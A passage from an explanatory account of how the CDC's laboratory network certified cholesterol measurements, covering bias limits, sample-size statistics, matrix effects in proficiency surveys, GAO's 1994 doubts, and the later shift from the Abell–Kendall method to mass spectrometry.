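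| Specimens whose two results disagreed too much | One |
| Specimens too far from the reference value | None, after setting aside at most one |

The fitted line catches errors that change with concentration. A system that read 4% high at 200 and 4% low at 280 might have an average bias near zero, but it would fail at 200.

The limit on the average size of the differences catches products like the AccuMeter, the home test whose high and low errors partly canceled out. It also makes the test stricter than the two national goals. A system that just meets both goals, with a bias of 3% and a CV of 3%, would probably fail. If its errors follow a bell curve, its differences from the reference average about 3.5% in size. At that CV, the bias has to be below about 2.2% for the expected average size to fall under the limit.

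To find outliers, the network compared the difference between each specimen's duplicate results with the system's average difference. Suppose a system's duplicates differ by 3 mg/dL on average, or 1.4%. The limits are four times those averages, 12 mg/dL and 5.6%. A specimen with results of 210 and 224 mg/dL exceeds both limits and counts as an outlier. A less repeatable system has a larger average difference and therefore wider limits, which is one reason a separate limit on the CV is needed.

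A system that met every limit received a Certificate of Traceability, valid for two years. The certificate covered one combination of instrument, reagent and calibrator, and listed its bias, CV and total error. The network did not use total error to decide which systems passed, so a manufacturer could not make up for a large bias with a very low CV.

### Correcting the calibrator

The comparison could improve patients' results even when a system failed. Suppose a system reads 4% high on patients and its calibrator has a labeled value of 210 mg/dL. The manufacturer can change the label to 210/1.04, or about 202, and results at every hospital using the calibrator will fall by about 4%. The CDC advised manufacturers to store extra frozen portions of the specimens to measure again after such a change. The fee included one repeat of the calculations.

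Any error at the network laboratory passes into the calibrator too. If that laboratory's results are 0.7% low, the manufacturer will calibrate its product 0.7% below the CDC's scale. A hospital's routine quality control would not reveal this, because it checks whether results stay the same over time.

### When the network laboratory is wrong

A network laboratory's bias can also decide whether a product passes. If a product reads 2.8% high against the CDC, it meets the national goal. If a network laboratory that reads 0.7% low tests it, the result is:

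Apparent bias = 1.028 / 0.993 − 1 ≈ +3.5%

The product fails, but at a network laboratory that reads 0.7% high, it would appear only 2.1% high and pass. About one in 20 of the network's monthly results were at least 0.7% low, and about as many were at least 0.7% high. Measuring more specimens would not average this error out.

The CDC responded by allowing manufacturers an extra 0.3%, raising the limit on bias to 3.3%. Myers and colleagues explain that half of the network laboratories' biases were within 0.3% of zero. The allowance therefore covers a typical error but not a large one. A product exactly 3% high would still fail whenever the network laboratory read more than about 0.3% low. With the network's standard deviation of 0.45%, that would happen about a quarter of the time, even with no random error in the comparison. The product in the example would still fail too, with its apparent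 bias of 3.5%.

The allowance also lets some inaccurate products through. A product that reads 3.9% high would appear 3.2% high at a network laboratory that itself reads 0.7% high, so it would pass. *Certification of cholesterol measurements by the national reference method laboratory network* had recommended an even wider limit of 3.5% for clinical laboratories, because too many good laboratories would fail at 3.0%.

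### How many specimens are enough

Random error makes the measured bias uncertain as well. For 40 independent measurements with a CV of 3%, the standard error of the average is

3% / √40 ≈ 0.47%

The actual uncertainty was larger because the network calculated the bias from only 20 results, the first measurement of one specimen from each run, and used the other 60 only to find outliers. That makes the standard error 3%/√20, or 0.67%, and the 95% margin about 1.3%. The network probably did this because two specimens in the same run share a calibration, so their errors are not independent. Still, if half the variance came from differences between runs, using all 80 measurements would have reduced the standard error to about 0.53%.

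Many instruments had less scatter than the goal allowed. The next table shows the chance that a product would meet the limit on average bias, assuming a CV of 2%, which gives a standard error of 0.45%, and a network laboratory with no bias.

| Product's true bias | Limit of 3.0% | Limit of 3.3% | Limit of 3.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 2.8% | 67% | 87% | 94% |
| 4.0% | 1% | 6% | 13% |

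Raising the limit from 3.0% to 3.3% greatly reduces the number of acceptable products that fail and only slightly increases the number of unacceptable ones that pass.

Tetrault and colleagues calculated that at least 23 samples are needed to detect a 3% bias with 90% power when the CV between laboratories is 3%. In other words, if a laboratory really is 3% off, a comparison on 23 samples will reveal that it has a bias nine times out of ten. This is easier than deciding which side of a 3% limit a product is on. To distinguish a bias of 4% from one of 3% with the same power, chemists would need about

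(1.645 + 1.282)² × 3² / 1² ≈ 77 measurements

assuming a CV of 3%, negligible scatter in the reference method and a 5% risk of wrongly failing a product at exactly 3%. The network's 20 measurements were plenty to catch a product that read 6% high, but chance played a part in decisions near the limit.

The CDC added a significance test (a Z-test) to check whether a product's bias differed from the national goal. The calculation used a CV of 3% for every product. With each product's own CV, a very repeatable product could have failed while a more erratic one with the same apparent bias passed. The test seems to have added little, however, because with 20 measurements an apparent bias would have to exceed about 4.1% to be significantly above the 3% goal, and the ordinary limits already exclude such products.

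### Six specimens for a clinical laboratory

A clinical laboratory could not reasonably collect 40 specimens and pay $5,000 to check one instrument. The CDC designed a smaller comparison for it.

| | Manufacturer | Clinical laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Patient specimens | 40–50 | 6 |
| Measurements on the tested system | 2 per specimen, over 20 runs in all | 6 per specimen, over 3 days |
| Abell–Kendall measurements | 2 per specimen | 1 per specimen |
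| Basic fee in 2004 | $5,000 | $375 |
| Validity of certificate | 2 years | 6 months |

The laboratory chose two specimens between 100 and 200 mg/dL, two between 200 and 240, and two above 240. The highest had to be at least 100 mg/dL above the lowest, because a line fitted to six closely spaced points would give unreliable estimates at 200 and 240. Laboratories had to meet the same 3% limits as manufacturers on bias at those two levels, average bias and CV, and the CDC gave them the same extra 0.3% allowance.

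The laboratory's results also needed a correlation of at least 0.975 with the reference values. This was easy to meet, since results for specimens at 170, 190, 210, 230, 250 and 270 mg/dL could scatter by about 8 mg/dL around a straight line and still pass. Because correlation ignores a constant percentage bias, the requirement mainly detects erratic results. Sources differ on the limit. Myers and colleagues and GAO give 0.975 as the correlation, but the CDC's 2004 protocols apply that number to the squared correlation, which is stricter. CDC's *Total Cholesterol (TC) Certification Protocol Using TC-IDMS RMP* (2022), written for comparisons with mass spectrometry, sets the squared correlation at 0.95, which is almost the same as a correlation of 0.975.

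The laboratory made its 36 measurements on just three days, so an error in one day's calibration would affect all 12 of that day's results. If the measurements were independent, a CV of 3% would give the estimated bias a standard error of 0.5%. But the standard error would be about 1.3% if half the variance came from differences between days, and a laboratory with a lasting bias of 2% could then easily appear to be anywhere from 1% to 3% high. The certificate's short validity partly makes up for this, because a laboratory that renews it every six months is tested on 12 different days over two years.

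### Adding up the chain

Certification compares a product with the CDC's method, which reads about 1.5% above the definitive method. A product that reads 3% above the CDC's method is therefore about 4.5% above the definitive method (1.03 × 1.015 ≈ 1.045), while one that reads 3% below the CDC's method is only about 1.5% below the definitive method.

The gap can be larger if the network laboratory is also inaccurate. The table shows the results for a specimen that contains 200 mg/dL by the definitive method, with every later step at its upper limit.

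| Step | Difference from the step before | Result | Total difference from the definitive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitive method | – | 200.0 mg/dL | – |
| CDC reference method | +1.5% | 203.0 mg/dL | +1.5% |
| Network laboratory | +1.0% | 205.0 mg/dL | +2.5% |
| Certified product | +3.3% | 211.8 mg/dL | +5.9% |

The network laboratory and the product would rarely both be at their limits in the same direction. The 1.5% also does not count as an error when classifying patients, because the cut-offs are on the CDC's scale. The product in the table is 4.3% above that scale, which is still more than the national goal.

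Two certified products can also disagree. For a patient at 240 mg/dL on the CDC's scale, a product that reads 3% high would give about 247, and one that reads 3% low would give about 233. If the patient changed doctors and the new doctor's laboratory used the lower-reading product, the result could drop by 14 mg/dL, from "high" to "borderline-high", without any change in the patient's cholesterol.

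### What a certificate did not cover

A certificate applied to specific lots, or batches, of reagent and calibrator. CDC's *List of Analytical Systems & Reagents Certified for Total Cholesterol by Abell-Kendall* (2024) identifies both by lot number. Roche's Cobas system has one entry from March 2023 and another from May, with new reagent and calibrator lots. Siemens has two entries for the ADVIA 1800 because it offers two cholesterol reagents for that instrument. A meter from ACON Laboratories, tested in China, has separate entries for fingertip blood, whole blood, plasma and venous serum.

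**Later lots.** The manufacturer was responsible for keeping new lots on the same scale. Myers and colleagues stress that a comparison represents "only one point in time" and write that the network encouraged manufacturers to certify new lots when they could. If only the lots had changed, the manufacturer could use the shorter test described in CDC's *Total Cholesterol Recertification Protocol for Manufacturers* (2004). A change to the instrument or to a reagent's formula required the full test. The shorter test required 10 specimens in 10 runs, so at a CV of 3% the standard error was nearly 1%. It saved the manufacturer much of the work of collecting and measuring specimens, but the fee fell only from $5,000 to $4,000.

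CDC officials told GAO that the network tested only a system's potential to meet the goals. A hospital with a certified analyzer could still report inaccurate results if it neglected maintenance or quality control. The laboratory version of the test could reveal such problems only if the laboratory applied for it and the problem was present on the three test days.

Many laboratories combined an instrument from one company with a reagent or calibrator from another. The manufacturers' certificates did not cover these combinations unless someone had tested the components together. Combinations could be inaccurate, as with the Olympus analyzer that read 5.3% high with Technicon's reagents. CDC made such laboratories responsible for establishing their own traceability and strongly recommended that they compare their results with a network laboratory's.

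Certification was also limited evidence that a method was accurate on unusual specimens. Both protocols excluded serum with visible jaundice, broken red cells or very high triglycerides, and the laboratory protocol called for donors in generally good health. The CDC wrote that the manufacturer's test was meant to verify "the calibration, not the robustness" of a method. A certified enzyme test might therefore be accurate for most patients but inaccurate for someone with liver disease, whose bilirubin could interfere with the color reaction.

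### Voluntary, with pressure from the FDA

Certification was voluntary for manufacturers and laboratories. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to clear a cholesterol test before a company could sell it, and by 1994 the FDA was asking manufacturers to compare their systems with the network's method. But GAO reports that the FDA did not formally require traceability, because some products already on the market had never established it.

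The FDA strengthened its request the next year, when its *Guidance for 510(k)s on Cholesterol Tests* (1995) advised manufacturers to submit a network certificate with their applications. Those that did could skip the usual study comparing their product's accuracy with that of an existing one. A product that did not meet the 3% guideline could still be sold, but the FDA advised disclosing the failure on its label.

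The guidance also recommended trials in doctors' offices, so that products were tested by the people who would use them. The network's own certification did not require this. For quantitative tests on blood from a vein, the guidance recommended at least three offices, with 40 specimens at each, split between the office and the manufacturer's site. For fingertip tests, each person also gave blood from a vein, which went directly to a network laboratory.

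By 2004 the FDA was asking for certification of all devices that measured total, HDL or LDL cholesterol, according to the CDC's *Cardiovascular Disease*. When FDA reviewers assessed the Cholestech LDX, a desktop analyzer, they confirmed its certification with the manufacturer and on the CDC's public list. So manufacturers had a practical reason to take part, even though certification remained voluntary. Clinical laboratories had much less reason to apply, and few did.

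## 1980–2000: how far bias fell in US laboratories

GAO reports that 170 laboratories applied to the network for a certificate in 1991 and 58% passed. In 1992, 167 applied and 79% passed. The rise is too large to be due to chance, but it doesn't show that US laboratories as a whole had improved. A laboratory that failed could correct its calibration and apply again, so some that failed in 1991 may have been among those that passed in 1992. The applicants were also volunteers, and there were few of them. By October 1993, 154,403 US laboratories had registered with the federal government, about 900 times the number that applied in either year, although not all of them tested cholesterol.

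Surveys in which many laboratories measure the same serum give a broader picture, but their results can describe three different quantities. Suppose five laboratories repeatedly measure a serum with a reference value of 200 mg/dL, and their averages are 188, 194, 200, 206 and 212. The group's average bias is zero because the high and low results cancel. The scatter between laboratories, as a CV, is 4.7%. The individual laboratories' biases range from −6% to +6%, and two of the five miss the national goal of 3%.

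If all five laboratories started reading 10 mg/dL higher, the scatter would barely change, but the average bias would be +5%. Each patient's result comes from one laboratory, so an average bias near zero does not guarantee that the result is accurate.

### Scatter between laboratories, 1949–1990

The longest record is of how much results varied between laboratories. GAO took the figures below from the two reports by NCEP's laboratory panel. The last column shows the range that would contain about 95% of laboratories' results for a sample with a true value of 240 mg/dL, if the laboratories were right on average.

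| Year | Scatter between laboratories (CV) | Range for a sample at 240 mg/dL |
|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 23.7% | 129–351 |
| 1969 | 18.5% | 153–327 |
| 1980 | 11.1% | 188–292 |
| 1983 | 6.4% | 210–270 |
| 1986 | 6.2% | 211–269 |
| 1990 | 5.5–7.2% | 214–266 to 206–274 |

The CV fell by almost three quarters between 1949 and 1983, then stayed at about 6% until the series ended in 1990. The CDC set up its network only in 1989, so the network cannot have caused the fall.

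Laboratories came to agree mainly because their biases moved closer together. Their repeatability improved much less: when a single laboratory measured the same material over a long period, its results typically had a CV of 4.1% in 1975 and 3.5% in 1985. Taking 3.8% as a rough figure for 1980, the spread of the laboratories' biases that year was about

√(11.1² − 3.8²) ≈ 10.4%

The same calculation gives 5.1% for 1986, so the spread of biases halved in six years.

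The scatter among laboratories doesn't show whether their average was also moving toward the reference value. In the Wisconsin survey of 1964–66, the 69 laboratories read 13.5 mg/dL too high on average, or 6 to 7% at cholesterol levels of 200 to 220 mg/dL. Because the survey covered one state, it gives only a rough starting point for the average bias of US laboratories.

### Fresh-frozen serum in 997 laboratories

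Ross and colleagues measured average bias more reliably in a 1993 joint study by CAP and the CDC. According to GAO, 997 laboratories from the CAP survey measured a pool of fresh-frozen serum alongside one of CAP's freeze-dried samples. The researchers left out laboratories with incomplete data or very erratic results, such as a bias of 25% or more, which made the rest look somewhat more consistent than the full group.

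On the fresh-frozen serum, 900 results had a mean bias of 0.1% and a CV of 4.6%. The CV includes differences between laboratories, while the national goal of 3% applies to repeated measurements within one laboratory, so the two are not comparable. GAO nevertheless describes the CV as slightly above the goal.

The mean was close to zero because large positive and negative biases canceled out. Ross and colleagues grouped the laboratories by method, meaning the combination of instrument and reagent, and calculated the bias of each of the 37 methods. GAO reproduces these biases and the number of laboratories using each method, a total of 748 laboratories.

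| Bias of the method | Methods | Laboratories | Most extreme method |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 3% high | 7 | 97 (13%) | AM Perspective, +6.3% |
| Within 3% | 24 | 519 (69%) | – |
| More than 3% low | 6 | 132 (18%) | Electronuclear Gemini, −5.6% |

Weighted by the number of laboratories, these biases average +0.1%, which matches the study's overall mean. Their average size, ignoring direction, is 2.3%.

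GAO quotes the study as finding that 13 methods, or 41%, exceeded the 3% limit, but 13 of the 37 methods is 35%. The list contains 13 methods with a bias above 3% and two more, the Abbott TDX and the Coulter Dacos, whose bias rounds to 3.0%. Counting those two gives 15 of 37, or 41%. Only 31% of the laboratories used the 13 methods above 3%.

The same data show how much of the scatter came from the methods themselves. Across the 748 laboratories, the method biases had a standard deviation of about 2.8%. If every manufacturer had corrected its calibration perfectly, the CV between laboratories would have fallen from 4.6% to about

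√(4.6² − 2.8²) ≈ 3.6%

The remaining 3.6% came from differences between laboratories that used the same method and from random error. A manufacturer could do little to reduce either by changing its calibrator's value.

Laboratories performed much better when judged by total error. After adjusting for matrix effects, Ross and colleagues found that 92 to 93% of results were within 8.9% of the reference value. They explained that laboratories using some of the biased methods agreed closely with one another, so their results could stay within 8.9% even though the method failed the bias goal.

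### How survey samples misrepresented some instruments

CAP's regular surveys used processed serum, so part of the scatter they recorded did not occur in patients' results. In *Matrix effects on proficiency testing materials*, Naito, Kwak and colleagues measured this distortion, called a matrix effect, in 112 Veterans Affairs laboratories. Each laboratory received fresh serum and CAP's 1990 survey material by overnight mail and measured both three times in the same run. Six of the eight main groups of instruments had significant matrix effects.

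The next table combines these results with the biases from the CAP–CDC study for six instruments that appear in both. The last column estimates what a survey would have shown. These estimates are approximate because the studies involved different laboratories and sometimes grouped slightly different models together.

| Instrument | Bias on fresh-frozen serum | Matrix effect of survey material | Likely apparent bias in a survey |
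|---|---|---|---|
| DuPont Dimension | +2.2% | −8.9% | −6.9% |
| Beckman Synchron CX | −3.2% | −5.5% | −8.5% |
| Kodak Ektachem | −4.9% | +4.4% | −0.7% |
| IL Monarch | +1.0% | −3.1% | −2.1% |
| Baxter Paramax | +1.5% | −2.4% | −0.9% |
| Abbott Spectrum | +0.1% | −0.3% | −0.2% |

The Dimension met the 3% goal on fresh-frozen serum but would have failed it badly on survey material. The Ektachem's two errors nearly canceled out on survey material, but it read patient samples almost 5% low. A laboratory director who relied on the survey would have trusted the wrong instrument. The Ektachem's errors would follow this pattern if someone had calibrated it with processed serum, although neither study establishes that as the cause.

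Matrix effects may also explain why survey scatter stopped falling after 1983. Among 103 Veterans Affairs laboratories in the eight groups, the matrix effects had a standard deviation of about 4.3%. Added to a true scatter of 4.6%, and assuming the two were unrelated, this gives

√(4.6² + 4.3²) ≈ 6.3%

That is in the middle of the 5.5 to 7.2% recorded for 1990. The match is partly luck, since nearly half of these hospitals used Kodak instruments, whose true biases offset their matrix effects. But laboratories' results for patients may well have continued to converge after 1983 without this showing in the surveys.

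### Individual laboratories and the 3% goal

The best figures on the bias of individual laboratories come from a standardization program that the Department of Veterans Affairs ran with the CDC. It included 174 hospital laboratories and outpatient clinics. GAO reports that 63.2% of them had a bias of 3% or less, and 87% had 5% or less. Both figures fit a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 3.3%.

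This is better than the estimate for 1986 from the CAP survey, in which about 44% of laboratories were within 3% and 67% within 5%. But matrix effects had inflated the biases in that estimate, so the real improvement was smaller. The Veterans Affairs laboratories also had the CDC's help, and more than a third still missed the goal.

GAO describes accuracy on fresh serum in the 112-laboratory study as good, but the study could not show how many hospitals were accurate, because Naito and colleagues chose laboratories that they had already standardized to within 3% of the CDC's values on fresh serum. About 110 of the program's 174 laboratories (63.2%) were within 3%, so the study probably included nearly all of the accurate ones and few of the others. Choosing accurate laboratories was a sound way to isolate matrix effects.

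Shortly before the network began, a much smaller survey had found worse results. *Interlaboratory proficiency survey of cholesterol and high-density lipoprotein cholesterol measurement* compared nine local laboratories with the Northwest Lipid Research Center on frozen plasma. Six of the nine had a bias of more than 3% between 200 and 240 mg/dL, the range where the cut-offs are. The researchers wanted to know whether the national attention to cholesterol had improved testing, but they found no improvement over earlier surveys. Meanwhile, the number of cholesterol tests in these laboratories had risen by 79%.

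In 1994 CAP again sent out fresh-frozen serum, to about 10% of the roughly 7,000 laboratories in its chemistry survey. The average bias was −0.05%, which Myers and colleagues cite as evidence of excellent agreement with the reference method. That average is good evidence that US laboratories as a group were on the CDC's scale, but not that each method was accurate. In the earlier study the average bias was only 0.1%, even though nearly a third of laboratories used a method that was more than 3% off.

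By the early 1990s average bias was far below 3%, probably much lower than in the 1960s. The evidence does not justify claiming that laboratories in general had a bias under 3%. Five in eight laboratories in the Veterans Affairs program did, and the 1994 average does not show whether that share had grown.

Myers and colleagues also report that nearly 95% of participants in the two main US survey schemes used systems certified through the network. In 1994, CDC officials gave GAO a similar figure for a different quantity, estimating that 95% of the most common types of instrument systems had certificates. Both figures measure the coverage of certification, not the accuracy of results in ordinary laboratories.

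Coverage was high by 1994, yet in a 1993 study a third of methods missed the limit. Manufacturers may have corrected their calibrators in between, as the network intended, or the systems may have performed better when manufacturers ran them than when hospitals did. Distinguishing these explanations would require knowing each method's bias in ordinary laboratories before and after certification.

### Doctors' offices and health fairs

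Nearly all of these figures come from hospitals, which made up only 6% of registered laboratories in 1993, while doctors' offices made up 59%. Hospitals usually have larger workloads, so their share of cholesterol tests was surely higher than 6%, but GAO could find no national count of the tests or the laboratories that performed them. Federal officials thought as many as 50,000 more laboratories should have registered but had not.

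Such offices often used desk-top analyzers. GAO gives the average biases for four of those that Miller and colleagues tested in 1993.

| Analyzer | Fingertip blood | Whole blood from a vein | Plasma from a vein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflotron | +4.1% | −0.8% | −0.3% |
| Abbott Vision | +8.4% | +4.0% | +3.6% |
| Kodak DT-60 | +2.6% | – | +2.4% |
| QuickRead | +18.4% | +16.5% | +1.8% |

The QuickRead was accurate enough on plasma, but with fingertip blood it would have read a cholesterol level of 200 mg/dL as 237. A fifth machine, the Liposcan, put 37% of fingertip samples and 48% of whole-blood samples from a vein in too low a category, which would have wrongly reassured many people.

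A machine's measured bias could also vary between studies. The DT-60 read 1.6% high at 200 mg/dL in Kaufman and colleagues' 1990 test, 2.4% high on plasma in Miller and colleagues' test, and 2.6% low in the 13 laboratories that used it in the CAP–CDC study. All three results meet the goal, but they span five percentage points. Differences in reagent lots, samples or operators could each explain some of this spread, and a single study of any machine gives only a rough idea of its bias elsewhere.

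### The target of 90% by 2000

CDC's *Priority Area 15 Heart Disease and Stroke* tracks the federal accuracy objective. It reports that 53% of laboratories met the standard in 1985 and 84% in 1987, based on CAP survey laboratories that used enzyme methods. It gives no later figure.

In its final review of the objectives for 2000, CDC classed this one as having moved toward its target, with 84% of the planned gain achieved:

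(84 − 53) / (90 − 53) = 31/37 ≈ 84%

The review still used the figure from 1987. The government had no data for the 1990s and dropped the objective from its 2010 list, so nobody can tell from this record whether laboratories reached 90%. All of the reported gain came before the network existed and before NCEP published its first accuracy goals in 1988.

The 84% figure for 1987 looks more like the result of a test of total error than of a 3% limit on bias. CDC's tables don't express the accuracy standard as a percentage, so this inference rests on the scatter of the survey results. With a CV of 6.2% and results centered on the target, about 37% of results would be within 3% of the target, 58% within 5% and 85% within 8.9%. The inference may not hold if the laboratories using enzyme methods agreed much better than the rest.

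The 53% for 1985 is harder to explain. Scatter between laboratories hardly changed from 1983 to 1986, so less scatter could not have raised the share of laboratories within the limit from 53% to 84% in two years. A matrix effect in the 1985 samples could have put many accurate laboratories outside the limit, or the CDC may have compared results judged by different limits. Either would make the apparent improvement unreliable.

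### GAO's doubts and the health department's reply

In December 1994 GAO concluded that it was "impossible to know" whether laboratories were meeting the national goals, mainly because nobody had evaluated the full range of instruments and laboratories. It accepted that research, clinical and hospital laboratories were reasonably accurate under controlled conditions, but found much less evidence about doctors' offices and public screenings.

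Officials at the Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees the CDC and the National Institutes of Health, had reviewed a draft. They replied that cholesterol measurement had improved substantially and that accuracy nationwide was better than the draft suggested. They agreed that laboratories needed better standardization materials, free of matrix effects.

GAO's draft had also recommended assessing whether measurement error was causing doctors to misclassify patients. The department objected that information on misclassification already existed and that more work would define the problem further but not solve it. GAO withdrew the recommendation because the CDC and the National Institutes of Health were already evaluating laboratory performance and how doctors applied the guidelines. The final report made no recommendations.

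The department was right that processed samples had made some laboratories look worse than they were, and the fresh-serum results support its view of hospitals. But it was also defending its own programs, and those results did not cover the doctors' offices that made up most of the registered laboratories. GAO's doubt about those offices was justified. The dropped assessment could have supplied some of the data the government lacked in 2000.

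### Why laboratories came to agree

Scatter between laboratories fell from 18.5% in 1969 to 6.4% in 1983. The timing fits the spread of enzyme reagents and automated instruments in the 1970s. Enzymes replaced the direct acid tests, and automation replaced hand pipetting and timing, which had varied from one laboratory to another.

According to Boerma, results from enzymatic methods still varied between laboratories in 1979 as much as results from other methods, so the switch to enzymatic methods alone doesn't explain why scatter dropped so quickly after 1980. Better calibration is a more likely reason for the rapid drop, because the spread of laboratories' biases halved while their repeatability changed little. Laboratories that bought their instrument, reagent and calibrator from the same manufacturer would also have shared a scale, whereas earlier each might have prepared its own standard.

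This is an inference from the pattern of errors, since the surveys did not record what each laboratory had changed. Some of the agreement may also have been specific to the survey samples, which were processed serum. If manufacturers or laboratories adjusted their instruments to match those samples, survey results would have converged even where patients' results did not.

The network deserves no credit for the improvement before 1989, but the CDC may deserve some, because its reference serum had long given calibrators a common scale. The reference method and the network are separate achievements, so evidence that the method was valuable does not show that the network was necessary.

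Federal rules came too late to explain much of the fall in bias. Inspections under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments began only in September 1992. By August 1993 inspectors had made 6,200 visits and found major deficiencies, which GAO does not specify, in 500 laboratories. Inspections may well have helped the weakest laboratories later in the decade, but the law's 10% limit and its reliance on processed test samples made it an imprecise way to reduce bias.

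### How much the network can claim

Myers and colleagues, most of whom worked at the CDC, write that the network had a "major impact" on the reliability of US cholesterol testing. They cite the 95% coverage, the 1994 average, and a 1996 study in which Thienpont and colleagues compared four widely used systems with mass spectrometry on split patient samples. All four performed very well, and Thienpont and colleagues gave the network part of the credit. Their outside opinion is useful, but they tested only four popular systems, which cannot represent the whole market, and they did so only once, so the study cannot show how accurate the systems were before certification.

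Nakamura, Sato and Shimamoto (2003), in *Improvement in Japanese Clinical Laboratory Measurements of Total Cholesterol and HDL-cholesterol*, compared before-and-after results from the same 78 Japanese laboratories, each of which had gone through the network's total cholesterol comparison at least twice.

| | First comparison | Second comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Average bias, total cholesterol | −0.93% | −0.49% |
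| Scatter (CV), total cholesterol | 0.72% | 0.69% |
| Average bias, HDL cholesterol (46 laboratories) | −1.86% | −0.06% |

Over five years of follow-up, the average size of the laboratories' total cholesterol biases, ignoring direction, fell by the equivalent of about 1 mg/dL for a patient at 240 mg/dL. This change was not statistically significant. The improvement for HDL cholesterol was larger and statistically significant. Nakamura and colleagues concluded that the network's comparisons contribute effectively to better results for both tests.

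The laboratories were already close to the reference value for total cholesterol at the start, so they had little room to improve. They had also chosen to return for a second comparison, and the study had no matching group of laboratories that did not take part, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway. Nakamura ran the network's Osaka laboratory, so the evaluation was not independent. The study is weak evidence that comparison with the network reduces bias in total cholesterol measurements, and even weaker evidence about ordinary US laboratories with larger errors.

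The CAP–CDC study gives a rough upper limit on how much the network could have reduced scatter between laboratories by working through manufacturers. Perfect calibration of all 37 methods would have reduced this scatter by about one percentage point, from 4.6% to 3.6%. Laboratories had cut survey scatter by 17 points before the network existed. The limit could be somewhat higher, because the network had begun work before the study and manufacturers may already have corrected some methods.

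Lowering the CV from 4.6% to 3.6% through perfect calibration would still have been worthwhile. CAP calculated that each 1% of error puts about 3.7% of people in the wrong risk class. With a CV of 4.6%, the average error is about 3.7%, which misclassifies about 14% of people. With a CV of 3.6%, about 11% are misclassified. Ignoring day-to-day variation in patients' own cholesterol, perfect calibration would therefore have spared about three in every hundred people tested from misclassification. Patients whose laboratories used the methods with the largest biases would have benefited most.

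## 2000–2026: newer reference methods, harder tests and present accuracy

In 2011 CDC chemists announced that the agency would adopt mass spectrometry for standardizing cholesterol tests. Fifteen years later, the CDC and its network use it alongside Abell–Kendall. They have not been able to drop the Abell–Kendall method, mainly because HDL and LDL cholesterol are much harder to standardize than total cholesterol.

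### The CDC's own mass spectrometric method

The CDC's new method, like NIST's, uses isotope dilution. NIST bracketed each sample between two calibration mixtures, whereas the CDC's chemists drew a calibration curve from standards at several concentrations. They could therefore use one set of standards for samples with quite different cholesterol levels.

*Proposed serum cholesterol reference measurement procedure by gas chromatography-isotope dilution mass spectrometry* describes tests of a new method on 17 serum pools, 10 native samples and two NIST reference materials. The Abell–Kendall method gave results 1.6% higher on average than the new method, as it had against NIST's method in 1990. The new method differed from NIST's by 0.5% on average. The chemists also added a mixture of seven sterols to serum, and none interfered with the result.

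The new method had the advantage of measuring only cholesterol, but it was not more repeatable. Its CVs on the two levels of one NIST serum were 0.61% and 0.73%, whereas network laboratories running Abell–Kendall in the late 1990s averaged 0.33%. The studies were designed differently, so this comparison is rough.

Mass spectrometry has not proved easier to copy, either. CDC's *Member Certification Status from January 2020 challenge and forward* (2023) lists four laboratories that took the twice-yearly test for total cholesterol by mass spectrometry. By July 2023 they had passed 26 of 32 tests, or 81%, compared with 85% for Abell–Kendall. With so few tests, the difference could easily be due to chance.

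### Two certificates, two scales

A manufacturer can now have its product compared with either method. The protocol that CDC released in July 2022 for mass spectrometry keeps the 40 donors, the 20 runs and the 3.3% limit on bias, but to pass, a product must now also meet the 8.9% limit on total error. A product with a bias of 3.3% and a CV of 3% would meet the separate limits on bias and CV but fail because its total error is 9.2%.

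The 3.3% limit applies to both certificates, but the two scales are 1.6% apart. For a specimen that contains 200 mg/dL by mass spectrometry, these are the average results that would pass, ignoring any error by the network laboratory:

| Certificate | Lowest passing result | Highest passing result |
|---|---|---|
| Abell–Kendall | 196.5 mg/dL | 209.9 mg/dL |
| Mass spectrometry | 193.4 mg/dL | 206.6 mg/dL |

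A product that reads 208 would pass one comparison and fail the other. On this specimen, two products certified by the same method can differ by up to about 13 mg/dL, and two certified by different methods by up to 16.5. The CDC publishes a separate list for each certificate, so a laboratory that knows there are two scales can check which one its product was certified on.

The 3.3% limit includes an extra 0.3% to allow for the network laboratories' own bias. The CDC derived this allowance from Abell–Kendall results from 1995 to 2000, and the 2022 protocol applies it unchanged to mass spectrometry. It may be about right for the newer method, but the Abell–Kendall results are not evidence that it is.

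### A truer value or continuity

The Japanese laboratory physician Miida gives a practical reason for moving to mass spectrometry. The Abell–Kendall method is slow and depends on the technician's skill, and Miida fears that "there will be no successor in the near future".

For now, a few laboratories still have the skill. In 2023, seven network laboratories outside the CDC ran the method. CDC's *Certificate of Analytical Quality* (2026) confirms that one of them, Medpace Reference Laboratories in Cincinnati, met the criteria for total and LDL cholesterol by Abell–Kendall from August 2025 to January 2026. If the skill were lost, it would be hard to recover, because the network's first members needed in-person training as well as a written procedure.

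The network's rules also keep the old method in use. A laboratory must pass the Abell–Kendall test for total cholesterol before the CDC will certify it for HDL or LDL, because the reference procedures for both still end with Abell–Kendall chemistry.

Chemists can convert total cholesterol results from one scale to the other, but Miida writes that the data needed to convert HDL and LDL results do not yet exist. Abell–Kendall also counts other sterols, which may not be spread among the lipoproteins in the same proportions as cholesterol, so the difference in LDL could be larger or smaller than 1.6%.

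Moving only total cholesterol to the new scale would cause trouble too, because many laboratories calculate LDL with a formula that Friedewald published in 1972:

LDL = total cholesterol − HDL − triglycerides/5

A man with total cholesterol of 240 mg/dL, HDL of 50 and triglycerides of 150 has a calculated LDL of 160. On the mass spectrometric scale, his total is 236. If his HDL result stays on the old scale, his calculated LDL is 156. The change of scale alone lowers his total by 1.6% and his LDL by 2.4%.

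The case for keeping Abell–Kendall also applies to statins, now the most prescribed cholesterol drugs. According to Miida, two major statin trials, published in 1994 and 1995, measured LDL in the same way as the Lipid Research Clinics trial. Their results are therefore on the Abell–Kendall scale. The argument is weaker for later trials. They increasingly calculated LDL, and their papers often don't report the method, in which case keeping Abell–Kendall can't preserve a link to their results.

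The risk of losing the skill is a better reason to switch methods than the 1.6% offset, which chemists understand and can allow for. It is also a reason to act while laboratories can still run both methods on the same specimens. In 2023, three network members, in Osaka, Beijing and Cheongju in South Korea, were doing so for total cholesterol. Miida proposes a comparative study in Japan, followed by agreement with epidemiologists and doctors.

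With good data, the CDC could measure cholesterol by mass spectrometry and multiply the results by a fixed factor. Doctors could keep their cut-offs, and nobody would need to run Abell–Kendall. The drawback would be a scale that everyone knew was slightly too high.

### HDL and LDL depend on how chemists separate them

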